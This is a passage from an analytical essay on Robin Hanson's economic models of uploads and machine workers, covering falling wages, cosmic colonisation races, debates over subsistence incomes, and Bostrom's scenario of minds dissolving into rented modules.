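The predictions fit present-day people poorly. Collins reports that saving in developed Western countries is well below the golden rule, though some Asian countries come closer. Predicted discount rates, the yearly rates at which people mark down future benefits, also differ from measured ones. Hansson and Stuart tied the discount rate to long-run population growth and used European figures since 1500 to put it between zero and a few percent a year. Robson and Samuelson report measured rates as high as 12 to 20 percent. Adding mortality, which they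 put at 1 to 4 percent a year for most of human evolution, does not fully explain the difference. They suggest that shared dangers such as epidemics and bad winters account for some of it, since these can raise the discount rate that evolution favours.

Hanson could reply that modern people still have values that suited an older environment, as he said about small European families. That may be true, but then today's behaviour can't confirm the model. An equilibrium also shows where selection ends up, not how long it takes. Hanson argues from the mechanics of copying and lending that selection would be quick for uploads, and this argument would be about as strong without Hansson and Stuart's work. He also went further than their result on population size, arguing that values should come to favour the fastest growth that improving technology can sustain.

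In one respect the model suits uploads better than it suits people. The anthropologist Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, observed that it leaves out sexual reproduction. A daughter carries half her mother's genes, so selection should make a mother indifferent between one unit of benefit for herself and two for her daughter a generation later. In Rogers's simplest case, the long-run yearly interest rate is

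ln 2 ÷ (length of a generation) + (rate of population growth).

With generations of 28.9 years and no population growth, the formula gives 2.4 percent. A copy starts out identical to its original, so for uploads the 2 in the formula becomes a 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so only the growth term remains.

Hanson (1997) drew much the same conclusion in *Evolved Preferences*, a mailing-list post, though he credited the factor of two to Hansson and Stuart. He added a 1992 finding by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley that asexual reproduction selects for investors with logarithmic values, the greatest possible patience and the most accurate beliefs. He wrote that the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction should win out as people find ways other than sex to exchange information. He predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs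 by the rules of probability).

An upload with this kind of patience would still want a return for waiting. When the upload population doubles every month, a lineage that delays making a copy by a month must then make two to keep its share. A patient upload would therefore rush to invest and resist spending anything on itself.

Running fast makes saving harder. Hanson described uploads that live about 260 times as fast as ordinary people. If investments still returned 10 percent a year, these uploads would experience 260 years while waiting for that return, and anyone with ordinary human patience would rather spend the money. Hanson expected interest rates to rise if fast uploads could also build up wealth faster. Until then, only unusually patient uploads would keep investing.

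### Hanson's verdict on poorer copies

Hanson thought that heavily copied uploads might well become poorer per head, and that this "would not be a bad thing from their point of view". By copying themselves, they would have shown that they preferred many poorer copies to a single richer one. He compared them to parents, who could be rich and idle without children but choose the expense of having them.

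The case for creating copies is stronger in one way than the case for having children, who have no say in being born. A copy remembers agreeing to be made and starts life with the values that led it to agree. But this argument covers only uploads who chose to be copied. It doesn't cover the lawyer who won't work for less than $10,000 and loses her income because of someone else's choice. Hanson's remedy for people like her was to own other assets. The argument also leaves out uploads whose values an investor has altered with drugs or torture, and victims of theft, because pirates would decide how many copies of them to make. Hanson warned that an upload who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves".

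Even for willing copies, the verdict assumes that they still have a point of view and that agreeing to exist is good evidence that a life is worth living. But lenders would have picked these uploads partly for their readiness to agree. Hanson treated the copies' poverty as a possible objection and answered it in two sentences. He published his essay seven years before Bostrom drafted the paper that used the same economics as a warning.

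## Two models from 1998: machine workers and competing space colonists

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models the whole economy, whereas the contract lawyer example covers only one trade. The paper is undated, but its newest references are from 1998. That year he also wrote *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which analyses what kind of colonist a race to claim stars would favour.

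### The production function

Hanson began with a standard growth model, in which output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ.

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. The exponents measure how much each input affects output; for example, 1 percent more labour raises output by about α percent. More of one input makes the others more valuable, so better computers can raise the value of human work.

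In the model, labour is the sum H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people. Adding the two means that a machine can do exactly what a person does. The machines could be uploads or programs written from scratch.

Hanson made several other assumptions:

- The three exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output.
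- People can consume output or turn it into capital, and a computer of either kind costs P units of output.
- The human population and general technology grow at steady rates, P falls at a steady rate, and nothing in the model affects these rates.
- Capital never wears out, and investors can build it instantly.
- Investors demand a constant interest rate.
- The wage equals the extra output from one more worker.

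### Why wages rise and then fall

Someone who buys a computer has to earn interest on its price and recover the value it loses as new computers get cheaper. If the interest rate is I and computer prices fall at a rate d, a computer with price P must earn (I + d) × P a year. Suppose the hardware for one machine worker costs $20,000 and the interest rate is 10 percent. If hardware prices stay constant, an investor needs $2,000 a year. If prices halve every two years, d is about 35 percent and she needs about $8,900.

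Wages then go through three stages:

1. Computers are expensive, so a machine worker would have to earn more than a human does, and nobody builds one. Firms still buy ordinary computers as prices fall. Output per person rises, and wages rise with it.
2. The yearly cost of a machine worker falls until it equals the human wage, and investors start building them.
3. If the wage rises above that cost, investors build more machine workers until the extra labour pushes it back down. The wage therefore falls as fast as computer prices.

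Hanson compared this with the history of horses, which were more useful once people had carriages and much less useful once people had cars.

In the 1994 essay, wages could fall only to the lowest level that uploads would accept or could live on, because copying stopped there. The growth model has no such limit because it leaves out energy bills and other upkeep, so wages fall for as long as computers get cheaper. Hanson noted that wages could fall below human subsistence if machines could live on less.

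### Growth, wages and consumption

For his main example, Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that the human population grows 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. The output growth rates and doubling times below are his, and the other figures follow from his equations.

| | Humans do all the labour | Machine workers compete |
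|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| Output doubles in | 16 years | 18 months |
| Human wage | rises about 2.8% a year | halves every two years |
| Number of workers | grows 1.5% a year | doubles about every 10 months |

Growth speeds up partly because computers can now do human work, and they improve much faster than technology in general. The number of workers can also grow as fast as investors want, because it no longer depends on people having children.

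After ten years of this growth, output is about 90 times as large and there are about 2,900 times as many workers, so output per worker falls to about 1/32 of its original level. Hanson concluded that consumption per intelligent being, human or machine, would fall just as fast.

Consumption could vary widely around that average. If humans kept a constant share of all capital, their capital income would grow about 90-fold while their population grew by 16 percent. Hanson allowed for independent machine workers, which repay the investors who paid for them, and for machine workers that investors own outright. An owner could keep everything an owned machine earned beyond its upkeep, so average consumption is a poor guide to how the machines would live.

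The growth figures are sensitive to the exponents. When Hanson raised all three by 20 percent and slowed general technological progress to keep growth before machine workers about the same, the doubling time after their arrival fell to less than six months. He defended such fast growth by citing his own projection of historical trends. Its median forecast was that world output would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That has not happened, although he said the projection was very uncertain. This counts against his dates more than against his account of wages, which depends on how much machine workers cost, not when they arrive.

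### Work that only humans can do

In one variation, the owners of capital want some services from real humans, perhaps because human servants show status. If this work keeps an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Human wages then rise with output per person instead of following computer prices, and on Hanson's numbers would double about every 28 months. So a fairly small demand for human services could reverse his prediction for human wages. Upload wages would still follow computer prices, because uploads could not do these jobs.

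In another version, machines take over jobs gradually. Hanson ranks types of job by how much better humans are at them than computers, and machines take the jobs with the smallest human advantage first. The human wage is the yearly cost of a computer multiplied by the human advantage in the job machines will take next. If that advantage has an upper limit, human wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. Wages can keep rising if the advantage has no limit and increases quickly enough from job to job.

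In Hanson's example, the human advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way along the line of job types as it is a quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per human grows 22 percent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years. Over those years, the cost of a computer falls to a quarter of its starting level and the human advantage triples, so the human wage falls to three-quarters of its starting level. Output per human more than doubles.

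Hanson also modelled technology that improves with experience. In this version, shifting a little work from people to machines greatly sped up growth. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerated indefinitely. He preferred fixed rates of improvement for his main results because they gave more cautious estimates. He did not consider new kinds of jobs.

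### Recent models and the wage floor

Economists have returned to this question as AI has improved. Restrepo (2025) addressed it in *We Won't be Missed*, written for the National Bureau of Economic Research volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*. He assumed that computers could do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that the world's computing power would grow without limit.

Restrepo concluded, as Hanson had, that the cost of a machine replacement caps wages, because a firm will not pay a worker more than the value of the computing power needed to do her job. Computers eventually do at least part of every kind of work that growth depends on. People might keep some other jobs to themselves, perhaps in crafts or hospitality, but only because those jobs pay too little to be worth giving to a computer. Wages fall towards zero as a share of all income.

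Replacing workers with machines could take a long time. Restrepo put the world's computing power at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a worker took as much computing power as a brain has, all of today's computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people.

Unlike Hanson, Restrepo found a lower limit on total wages. He imagined a small but representative group of workers who leave the new economy and work as people did before AI. He assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs give twice the output, so the group would produce as much per head as the old economy did. If their work were worth less than that in the new economy, total output would rise if they left. An efficient economy would already have made that change, so total wages cannot be lower than they were before AI, though particular workers could still lose.

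Restrepo acknowledged that this argument fails if production depends on other finite resources, because the group would have to compete with the computers for them. In Hanson's model, doubling all the inputs less than doubles output, as if production also needed something in fixed supply, such as land. Each additional computer therefore adds less to output than the one before. In Restrepo's model, an extra unit of computing eventually adds the same amount to output however much there already is, so the upper limit on wages stops falling.

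Restrepo thought AI could help increase the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argued, the combined income from wages and scarce resources would still be higher than before. A farmer who owns her land would benefit, but a tenant could lose.

The wage floor also protects uploads much less than it protects humans. In Restrepo's model, a human can earn the value of the computing power needed to replace her, and she does not need that computing power to stay alive. An upload doing the same job might need about as much computing power just to run. Nearly all its wage would then pay for upkeep, leaving it at the subsistence wage described in the 1994 essay.

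In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubted that the floor would hold even for humans. They said that rare minerals, space and energy could still limit growth, and called the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compared full automation with none, but today's economy is already partly automated, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They added that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to change how income is divided.

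In their data, the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. At 8 percent a year, with Hanson's other numbers unchanged, output would grow about 14 percent a year and wages would take about eight years to halve. Progress has lasted longer in the graphics chips that run most AI, so 8 percent may be too low. Slower progress would delay the fall in wages but not prevent it.

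Several papers from 2026 find that automation can raise wages, but mostly while people still have work that machines can't fully take over. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimated that wages' share of output in twelve industrialised countries is still above the level that would maximise wages, so further automation should raise pay there. They attributed 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in this share. But they also found that wages would drop if the share were pushed below that level. This fits Hanson's model, in which automation first raises wages and later lowers them.

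Automation's effect on wages and labour's share of output depends largely on how easily firms can replace people with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when replacement is easier. According to *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an elasticity above one is enough to shrink labour's share, but wages fall only at an elasticity higher than any existing estimate. Those estimates come from an economy in which machines replace people imperfectly. Hanson's machine workers are perfect replacements, which makes the elasticity infinite.

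Human wages could also hold up even when almost all work is automated. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that labour income can survive if technology makes the remaining human work productive enough, or if investors add enough capital. Trammell described a case where machines do almost everything but humans still contribute something slightly different. Wages are then high but make up only a small part of total income.

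Barnett (2025) argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that this could happen if AI can replace humans in every job. Later that year, in *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) agreed that wages would collapse but expected most people to be much better off, because they would have income from investments and other sources. They published this on the blog of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have an interest in the optimistic conclusion. Their conclusion is close to Hanson's and leaves the same problem of people who own nothing.

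### A race for unclaimed stars

Nobody's preferences change in the growth model, but in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked which preferences would become common among colonists spreading from star to star. He called whatever a colony sends out to start another a "seed", and did not say whether it carried people, uploads or other machines.

A seed lands, builds up resources for a while and launches more seeds towards stars further out. Whoever arrives first keeps the star. Colonies choose how long to grow, how fast their seeds fly and how much protection to give them against dust and cosmic rays. Waiting longer lets a colony launch more seeds but delays the next generation.

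The number of seeds that arrive safely is

resources ÷ (cost of each seed × number launched for each survivor).

The colonists at the frontier will be those with the highest average speed, counting both travel and time spent growing, among those who average at least one surviving seed per colony. If more than one seed usually survived, a colony could launch a little earlier, accept fewer survivors and still have descendants, who would get ahead of everyone else. Hanson therefore expected competition to continue until, on average, only one seed from each star succeeded.

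In an invented example, two groups of colonists send out seeds that fly 10 light years at a tenth of the speed of light. The patient group spends 200 years at each star and has five successful seeds, while the hasty group spends 100 years and has one. After 6,000 years, the patient group has travelled 200 light years and the hasty group 300. The patient colonists may be better off and have far more descendants, but the hasty ones reach new stars first.

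Hanson found that under some conditions the fastest colonists should wait to leave until growth at their star begins to slow, because the extra resources are worth the delay. They would also be endlessly patient about investments that kept up with the frontier, but would see little point in spending on anything that didn't help them or their descendants keep moving.

Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling, leaves charcoal and ash, and barely touches the slow-burning trunks. The colonists would use up the resources that supported rapid growth and leave those that took too long to exploit, including most starlight. If those who fell behind kept their ancestors' values, they would hurry after the frontier instead of building stable, long-lasting civilisations.

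Hanson mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. A survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars had found that local matter intercepted less than 1 percent of each star's light. He argued that a wave of colonists could have passed through our region long ago and left the rest of this light unused. This is only one possible explanation, and he acknowledged that there would be no puzzle if such civilisations almost never arise.

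The result depends on nobody being able to enforce ownership of an empty star. Hanson thought enforcement would be hard when colonists travelled at a large fraction of the speed of light. If an owner could reserve a star in advance, arriving first would no longer decide who got it, and slower colonists could keep a place to settle. Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of personalities among our descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era.

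Selection also needs many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives competition many chances to act. Colonists who sent seeds over very long distances would go through few generations and might behave quite differently.

Hanson thought his most serious omission was later waves of slower colonists with other values, who might live on what the first wave left. A second wave that started from the same place at 79 percent of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume of space that the first wave reached in the same time. He also did not model how the values of those left behind might drift. These gaps matter because most of the colonised universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier.

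### How the models differ from the 1994 essay

Of the three arguments, only the one in the 1994 essay depends on uploads. The essay assumes that employers still need human minds, and its prediction about values depends on copies inheriting their originals' values. The growth model requires only workers that investors can copy or build for the price of a computer. Wages would fall in the same way even if these workers were programs with no preferences.

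The growth model does not cover what machine workers would want, or whether they would want to exist. The colonisation model does cover values. It assumes colonists who differ in their aims and pass those aims on, but it has no wages and does not require minds that anyone can copy. Bostrom later used this model in his argument that competition could eliminate everything of value.

The essay and the growth model also need secure property, because nobody would pay for a new worker without expecting a return. Selection in the essay favours lineages that earn the most from what they own, including by resting when rest makes them more productive. By contrast, a colony on the frontier that stopped to make better use of its star could lose the next star to colonists who left sooner.

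## Could incomes stay above subsistence?

Hanson and Bostrom both expected population to grow until most incomes were near subsistence, unless something prevented it. Hanson defended this view in a series of blog posts in September 2009. He was writing about our descendants in general, over thousands or millions of years, so his argument doesn't depend on uploads, though they would bring incomes near subsistence much sooner.

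### A brief rich era

Hanson argued in *This is the Dream Time* (2009) that today's high incomes are a short exception in a long history of poverty. If total income doubled just once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, which Hanson thought impossible with the 10⁷⁰ atoms in our galaxy. He expected fast-growing groups such as the Hutterites to eventually grow faster than the economy.

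Hanson took his title from the Aboriginal Australian "dreamtime", a legendary era that establishes a society's values and laws. He thought our descendants would remember the present as a time when people were rich enough to act on false beliefs and survive. His examples included medicine that doesn't make people healthier and parents having far fewer children than they could afford. After this period, he expected people's behaviour to fit their surroundings again, as it mostly did among hunter-gatherers.

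Hanson's *Future Fertility* (2009) gives the conditions for this prediction. Enough people must be free to choose how many children they have, at close to the real cost, and children must tend to inherit their parents' inclination to have more or fewer children, through genes or culture. Under these conditions, Hanson expected a substantial part of the population to be inclined to double at least once a century. Once the economy doubles more slowly than that, income per person falls until people can't afford more children.

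The condition about inheritance may be easy to meet. Collins's *Fertility is going to go up* describes a model in which fertility usually recovers to above replacement level within a few generations, even if genes account for fairly little of the variation. The model can't rule out cultural changes that keep pushing fertility down.

Hanson also appealed to history, asking whether anyone doubted that selection for the largest sustainable population had kept humans near subsistence for a million years, until about 1800. One reader objected that living standards in medieval Europe seem to have risen while the population roughly doubled, when land was plentiful and labour scarce. Hanson replied that income per person had hardly grown over that million years, as Malthus's theory predicts. That shows incomes stayed level, but not how far above subsistence they were.

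In 2024, Hanson looked back at the dreamtime essay and thought he had narrowly missed an important idea. He had noticed that the modern world has fewer distinct cultures and weaker selection among them, but he had let people's delusions distract him and overlooked how fast cultures were changing from within. He had also given little thought to how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. He now calls the problem cultural drift. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), an interview with him, covers it along with falling fertility and the possibility that civilisation is in its dream time. The difficulty of returning to adaptive behaviour makes the return to subsistence look rougher than it did in 2009, but it doesn't show how incomes could stay high.

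Wei Dai's *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to Hanson on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists six ways incomes could stay above subsistence: a world government that limits population, strong local defences, a need for more machinery and fewer people, unlimited growth, ideas that compete with children for resources, and regular disasters. Dai argued that the far future is hard to predict, and that someone who calls an outcome inevitable should first check that every alternative is improbable. He didn't claim that any of the six was likely.

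### Can resources keep up?

Hanson (2009) argued in *Limits to growth* that growth has to slow down. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his figures. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. Even if the economy could use all the matter within a million light years, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

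Dai answered that we don't completely understand physics or the nature of value, and quoted Hanson's earlier remark, "I know of no law limiting economic value per atom". Hanson replied that he was giving his best estimate, not claiming 99.9 percent confidence, and that present physics was good enough for that.

Caplan asked on Econlib (2009) why an economy couldn't grow by 1 percent or even 10 percent a year forever inside simulations. Each of us could rule a simulated universe, he argued, and few people would care whether it was accurate down to the microscopic level. Hanson thought virtual worlds might be very enjoyable but nowhere near good enough to count as growth on this scale. Even someone so cautious that she values an income only by its fourth root would give up an ordinary life today for one chance in 10³⁵ of a life 10¹⁴⁰ times richer. It's hard to imagine a simulation good enough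 for a sane person to take that bet.

This dispute matters less for uploads than it first appears, because an upload's subsistence costs are mostly hardware and energy. Better simulations could make a poor upload's life more enjoyable, but running another copy would still require more hardware and energy.

Expanding into space would provide room, though not fast enough. A reader of Caplan's blog, Tim Tyler, noted on Econlib that resources in space can grow at most with the cube of time. If colonists spread outwards at a constant speed, the distance they have reached is proportional to time, so the volume is proportional to time cubed. If copies double every year, then

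resources per copy ∝ t³ ÷ 2ᵗ,

where t is the number of years since the expansion began. This rises for a little over four years and then falls for good. From year 10 to year 20, the volume grows 8-fold and the number of copies grows 1,024-fold, so resources per copy fall 128-fold. In the following decade, they fall about another 300-fold.

Slower copying only delays the problem. If copies doubled once a century, the same 128-fold fall would happen between year 1,000 and year 2,000. In practice, copying would slow down once new copies could no longer pay for themselves. The population would then grow only as fast as the volume, by about 16 percent in the year after year 20 and 0.3 percent in the year after year 1,000. Most copies would remain near subsistence throughout.

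Using matter more efficiently would also delay the fall to subsistence. *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) suggests storing information in light instead of atoms. If engineers could convert all the Sun's protons and neutrons into photons, which nobody knows how to do, they might store about 10⁹⁷ bits, or about 10⁴⁰ for every atom in the solar system. Even if this made room for 10⁴⁰ times as many minds as storing one bit per atom, a population that doubled every year would fill the new space in about 133 years. The limits on processing are tighter, because a kilogram of matter converted entirely to energy can perform at most 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

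A commenter on Dai's list proposed sending surplus people into new universes. Hanson answered that being able to create a universe is different from being able to move 10⁷⁰ creatures into it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, argued that if making and settling a universe took few resources compared with what it contained, people could repeat the investment forever and outpace population growth. Hanson agreed that this would work if each new person could make a universe, but called that a much stronger assumption.

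### Limits on copying

A singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could limit the population everywhere. Bostrom favoured this escape from subsistence, and Hanson allowed for it too, saying selection would win "unless strong central controls prevent it". If a singleton capped the number of uploads, income per upload could rise for as long as hardware kept improving.

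Another commenter objected that such a government would have to last practically forever, which no human government could do. Dai replied that it might engineer a fertility limit into humans and then collapse. Evolution would probably find a way around the limit, but a later singleton could restore it. This may work for humans, who would need many generations to evolve past the limit. But a single upload that evaded it and doubled every month could have a billion copies in two and a half years if it could get the hardware, so a singleton that governed uploads would have to stay in power almost without interruption.

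The singleton's job would resemble the way a body controls its cells. Another reader pointed out that most healthy cells stop dividing when other cells signal them to, and that the immune system destroys many of those that don't. These controls sometimes fail, and the result is cancer. A fixed method of control would eventually select for uploads that could get around it, so the singleton would have to keep adapting.

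Incomes might stay above subsistence without a world government if local defences were strong enough. Nations, or even families, that could hold off invaders and immigrants could limit their own numbers and stay rich. Hanson accepted this, but said that it wouldn't keep the world's median income high, and that his predictions were mostly about the median, not the average.

Average and median income can differ greatly. Suppose regions that limit their numbers own 90 percent of the world's resources and live at twenty times subsistence, while people everywhere else multiply until they reach subsistence. The regions without limits have a tenth of the resources but about 69 percent of the people. The average income is almost seven times subsistence, but the median person is at subsistence. To raise the median above subsistence, the regions with limits would need more than 95 percent of all resources.

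For comparison, Hanson put today's average income at about twenty times subsistence and today's median at five to ten times.

Dai asked why the median should matter more than the average. Hanson said he didn't care about it more, but that theory makes clearer predictions about it. Dai thought this was a kind of bias, because if one person had half the world's income and everyone else lived at subsistence, that person could still preserve much of wild nature, for example, and the median wouldn't reflect it. Hanson's focus on the median seems reasonable if the question is how most people will live. But a great deal of wealth can exist even when the median is near subsistence, and his 1994 plan for ordinary humans to live off their investments depends on that wealth.

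Dai accepted that local defences alone might not be enough, and that something else would have to persuade most nations to limit their populations. He thought this would be easier than persuading every nation, which would be necessary if nations couldn't defend themselves. Hanson had allowed in *Future Fertility* that regions might limit births by force "for a time", but he gave no reason why they must eventually fail. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, a rich region might last indefinitely, even if most people lived elsewhere.

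### Machinery, ideas and disasters

Dai thought military competition might itself favour smaller populations. A nation's power depends on its mix of people and machinery. If it spends too much on raising people, it may have too little left for machines, and its rivals would then overtake it. It would therefore have to limit its population or risk conquest. Dai believed this was why China had adopted its one-child policy.

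Hanson replied only that Dai needed to learn more about the economics of growth. Dai said he still couldn't see the mistake. He added that once nations had claimed all available resources and reached the best mix of people and machines, they would stop adding people, and in peacetime the machines could make plenty of consumer goods. Yudkowsky guessed that Hanson expected typical individuals to spend almost everything their machines earned on reproduction, however many machines they had.

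Neither man mentioned that a worker with a great deal of equipment can still earn only her upkeep if somebody else owns it. Dai's argument also depends on a state strong enough to stop its citizens copying themselves but willing to let them enjoy the peacetime output. A rival that spent the same output on weapons or research would become more powerful, so competition between states could remove the luxuries even while it limited the population.

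Ideas could compete with children too. Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads from person to person. A meme may spread faster if it leads people to spend their time and money on promoting it instead of on raising children. Genes that help people resist such memes would also spread, but Dai thought the memes might keep their advantage.

Hanson objected that the argument applies to any spending that doesn't spread memes, so it would imply the end of most other pleasures as well as of large families. He added that having children may be a good way to spread a meme. Dai answered that even if memes favouring children became dominant, a new meme could appear at any time and divert resources again. *Staving off cosmic Malthus* similarly suggests that culture might keep changing faster than genes can adapt to it, but adds that computerised minds might evolve as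 fast as culture does.

Uploads make this escape much weaker. Persuading a stranger is slow and often fails, while copying an upload who holds a belief immediately produces another believer. A meme that encouraged its holders to copy themselves could spread by both persuasion and copying.

In discussion, Dai suggested that a few rich altruists could keep inventing entertainments so absorbing that most people wouldn't bother to have children. Another reader replied that the Amish had resisted the best modern attractions for generations and that most of their children stay in the community. Lenders could quickly select for the same resistance among uploads by refusing to pay for copies of anyone easily distracted.

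The least attractive way to keep incomes above subsistence is through regular disasters, such as plagues or wars, that kill enough people to leave plenty for the survivors. The economic historian Gregory Clark has estimated that English labourers' incomes peaked around 1450, about a century after the Black Death. But to hold back uploads that doubled every year, disasters would have to destroy half of them each year, or 99.9 percent every ten years. They would also have to destroy backups or hardware. Otherwise, the survivors could quickly replace the dead.

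### Could most spending go on display?

People buy expensive things partly to show that they can afford them. Dai suggested that this signalling might keep spending high, because it attracts mates and raises social status, which can lead to more descendants. Selection would then preserve some luxuries instead of removing them. Hanson expected some signalling in a subsistence life, but did not expect it to make up 99 percent of spending.

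Dai replied that most people wouldn't call a life with so much display "subsistence", and suggested the term "equilibrium lifestyle" instead. He then asked how sure Hanson was that display wouldn't take more than half of all spending, a question Hanson didn't answer.

Even this could be a subsistence limit by the definition in Hanson's 1994 essay. Suppose a contract lawyer needs $8,000 a year for running costs and rest, and clients hire only lawyers who spend another $12,000 on impressive virtual offices. She would look well off, but she would lose her clients if she gave up the office. Her subsistence income is therefore $20,000, and 60 percent of it goes on display. Whether her life is better than a plain one depends on whether she enjoys the office.

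Uploads might need less display than humans do. They wouldn't need to attract a mate to reproduce, and a client who has worked with one copy already knows a good deal about the others. A lineage with a strong reputation could do without impressive offices and charge less. Display would persist mainly where it proved something that a reputation couldn't.

### Caplan's small families

In *Good News About Subsistence* (2009), Caplan accepts Hanson's prediction for "flesh-and-blood lives" but finds it much less frightening than it sounds. Growth has to stop some day, he argues, but that was also true when there were only 10,000 people, and population and income per person have risen together since. The population might therefore grow vastly larger before incomes start to fall.

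Families could also protect themselves. A couple worried about their children's future wages could have fewer children and put the money they saved into a trust. If it invested in capital and land, which gain value as population rises, their descendants could stay rich. They would be a shrinking share of humanity, but they needn't die out as long as they kept replacing themselves. If a family stayed the same size while an equally large group doubled every century, the family's share of their combined population would fall from half to about 0.1 percent in a thousand years.

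One reader doubted that the majority would tolerate a small minority owning a disproportionate share of the world's resources, as would happen after a few generations. Voters in modern democracies have often wanted to redistribute such wealth. The human investors in Hanson's upload economy face the same risk of redistribution.

Caplan also warned against reading too much into the word "subsistence". Children might become so expensive that the average person could afford only two, while art, science and virtual reality became very cheap. Anyone willing to have one fewer child could then buy an enormous amount of fun. On this view, our descendants would be working to feed their children by choice, because they cared more about having children than we do.

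This reassurance works better for human parents than for uploads. Caplan's average person earns enough to raise two children and can spend some of that money on something else. An upload at the subsistence wage may earn only enough to keep itself running. It has no spending on children to cut, and if it spends less on hardware or rest, it earns less too. Uploads that own land or shares could still follow Caplan's advice, but a copy that starts life in debt would have nothing to put in the trust.

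## Bostrom's two worlds without value

Bostrom wrote *The Future of Human Evolution* to challenge what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution and technology will keep making the world better because they have done so in the past.

Bostrom first objected that past progress may have been luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 percent of the planets where it begins, before any creature can wonder about its origins. Creatures who do wonder must live on one of the remaining planets. They will look back on a long record of progress, so the record can't show that progress was likely. He also objected that even a reliable trend can end, and he spent the rest of the paper on this second objection.

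The paper describes two futures in which intelligence and complexity keep increasing while everything people value gradually disappears. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had already divided threats to humanity into "bangs", "whimpers" and other kinds. Both futures are whimpers, because neither involves a sudden disaster.

Bostrom wrote that we have no strong reason to believe either that evolution leads to such worlds by default or that it doesn't. He wanted readers who were confident in progress to become agnostic. Because this aim is modest, critics would have to show that a step in his argument is very unlikely, not just uncertain, to defeat it.

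### What Bostrom took from Hanson

Bostrom cited three works by Hanson in his notes. He cited the 1994 essay for the economics of uploading, and *Burning the Cosmic Commons* twice for the race to claim empty space. The third was another 1998 paper, *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, which he listed among works on how far luck explains our evolutionary past. He also thanked Hanson, Wei Dai and Rebecca Roache for comments.

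In his brief discussion of the economics, Bostrom added that a government couldn't rescue uploads by guaranteeing each of them an income while letting them copy freely. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every month, guaranteeing each of them $8,000 a year would cost about $33 million a year after 12 months. The government would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew.

In his paper, Bostrom was concerned more with what competition would do to minds than with poverty. Poverty makes that competition harsher because uploads near subsistence must be efficient to survive. His idea that uploads might hire out parts of their thinking doesn't come from Hanson's essay, where the copies are whole people. For speculation about future kinds of minds, Bostrom referred readers to Moravec's books, Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* and an unpublished 1996 manuscript by A. Chislenko.

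### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom's first world begins much as Hanson's does, with a few people who upload and make many copies of themselves. Scientists then learn to isolate single abilities, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to abilities from other uploaded minds. Bostrom called these abilities modules. A module that follows a common standard is worth more because it can work with many others, so standards spread. Some modules specialise in translating between standards.

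Uploads begin to pay for mental work they used to do themselves. An upload might buy time from an arithmetic firm when she does her accounts, then hire a language module to put her thoughts into words. Eventually she hires an executive module, which scans her goals and makes the decisions in her personal life. Other uploads prefer to do their own thinking, as some people like to knit their own cardigans. But they are less efficient, and over time they lose out to uploads who hire these services.

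Suppose the contract lawyer who would work for $8,000 a year spends $1,400 of that on running her own language ability, and she can rent an equally good one for $400. She can now offer the same work for $7,000. If enough lawyers do this, the wage falls to $7,000, and a lawyer who keeps her own language ability can no longer cover her costs. The same could happen with memory, planning and anything else that is cheaper to rent, through a series of small savings that don't require any lawyer to want the final result.

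For this process to end in a world with nobody in it, several things must be true:

- Scientists can separate a mind into modules that still work outside it.
- Modules from different minds can work together, either through common standards or through translators.
- Whole minds are less efficient than combinations of modules, even after the cost of finding modules and fitting them together.
- The combinations that win are not conscious, or at least have no welfare that matters morally.
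- Nobody protects the less efficient minds.

Bostrom himself doubted that modules would fit together so easily. A mathematics module might have to be tailored to a particular language module, and both to a particular executive module. Standards might then be almost unworkable, and the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind.

He noted that economists have studied a similar question about companies, starting with Ronald Coase's 1937 paper *The Nature of the Firm*. Coase argued that firms exist because buying everything on the market also has costs, such as finding suppliers and agreeing on terms. In the lawyer's case, if making the rented module work with the rest of her mind cost more than $1,000 a year, she would do better to keep her own.

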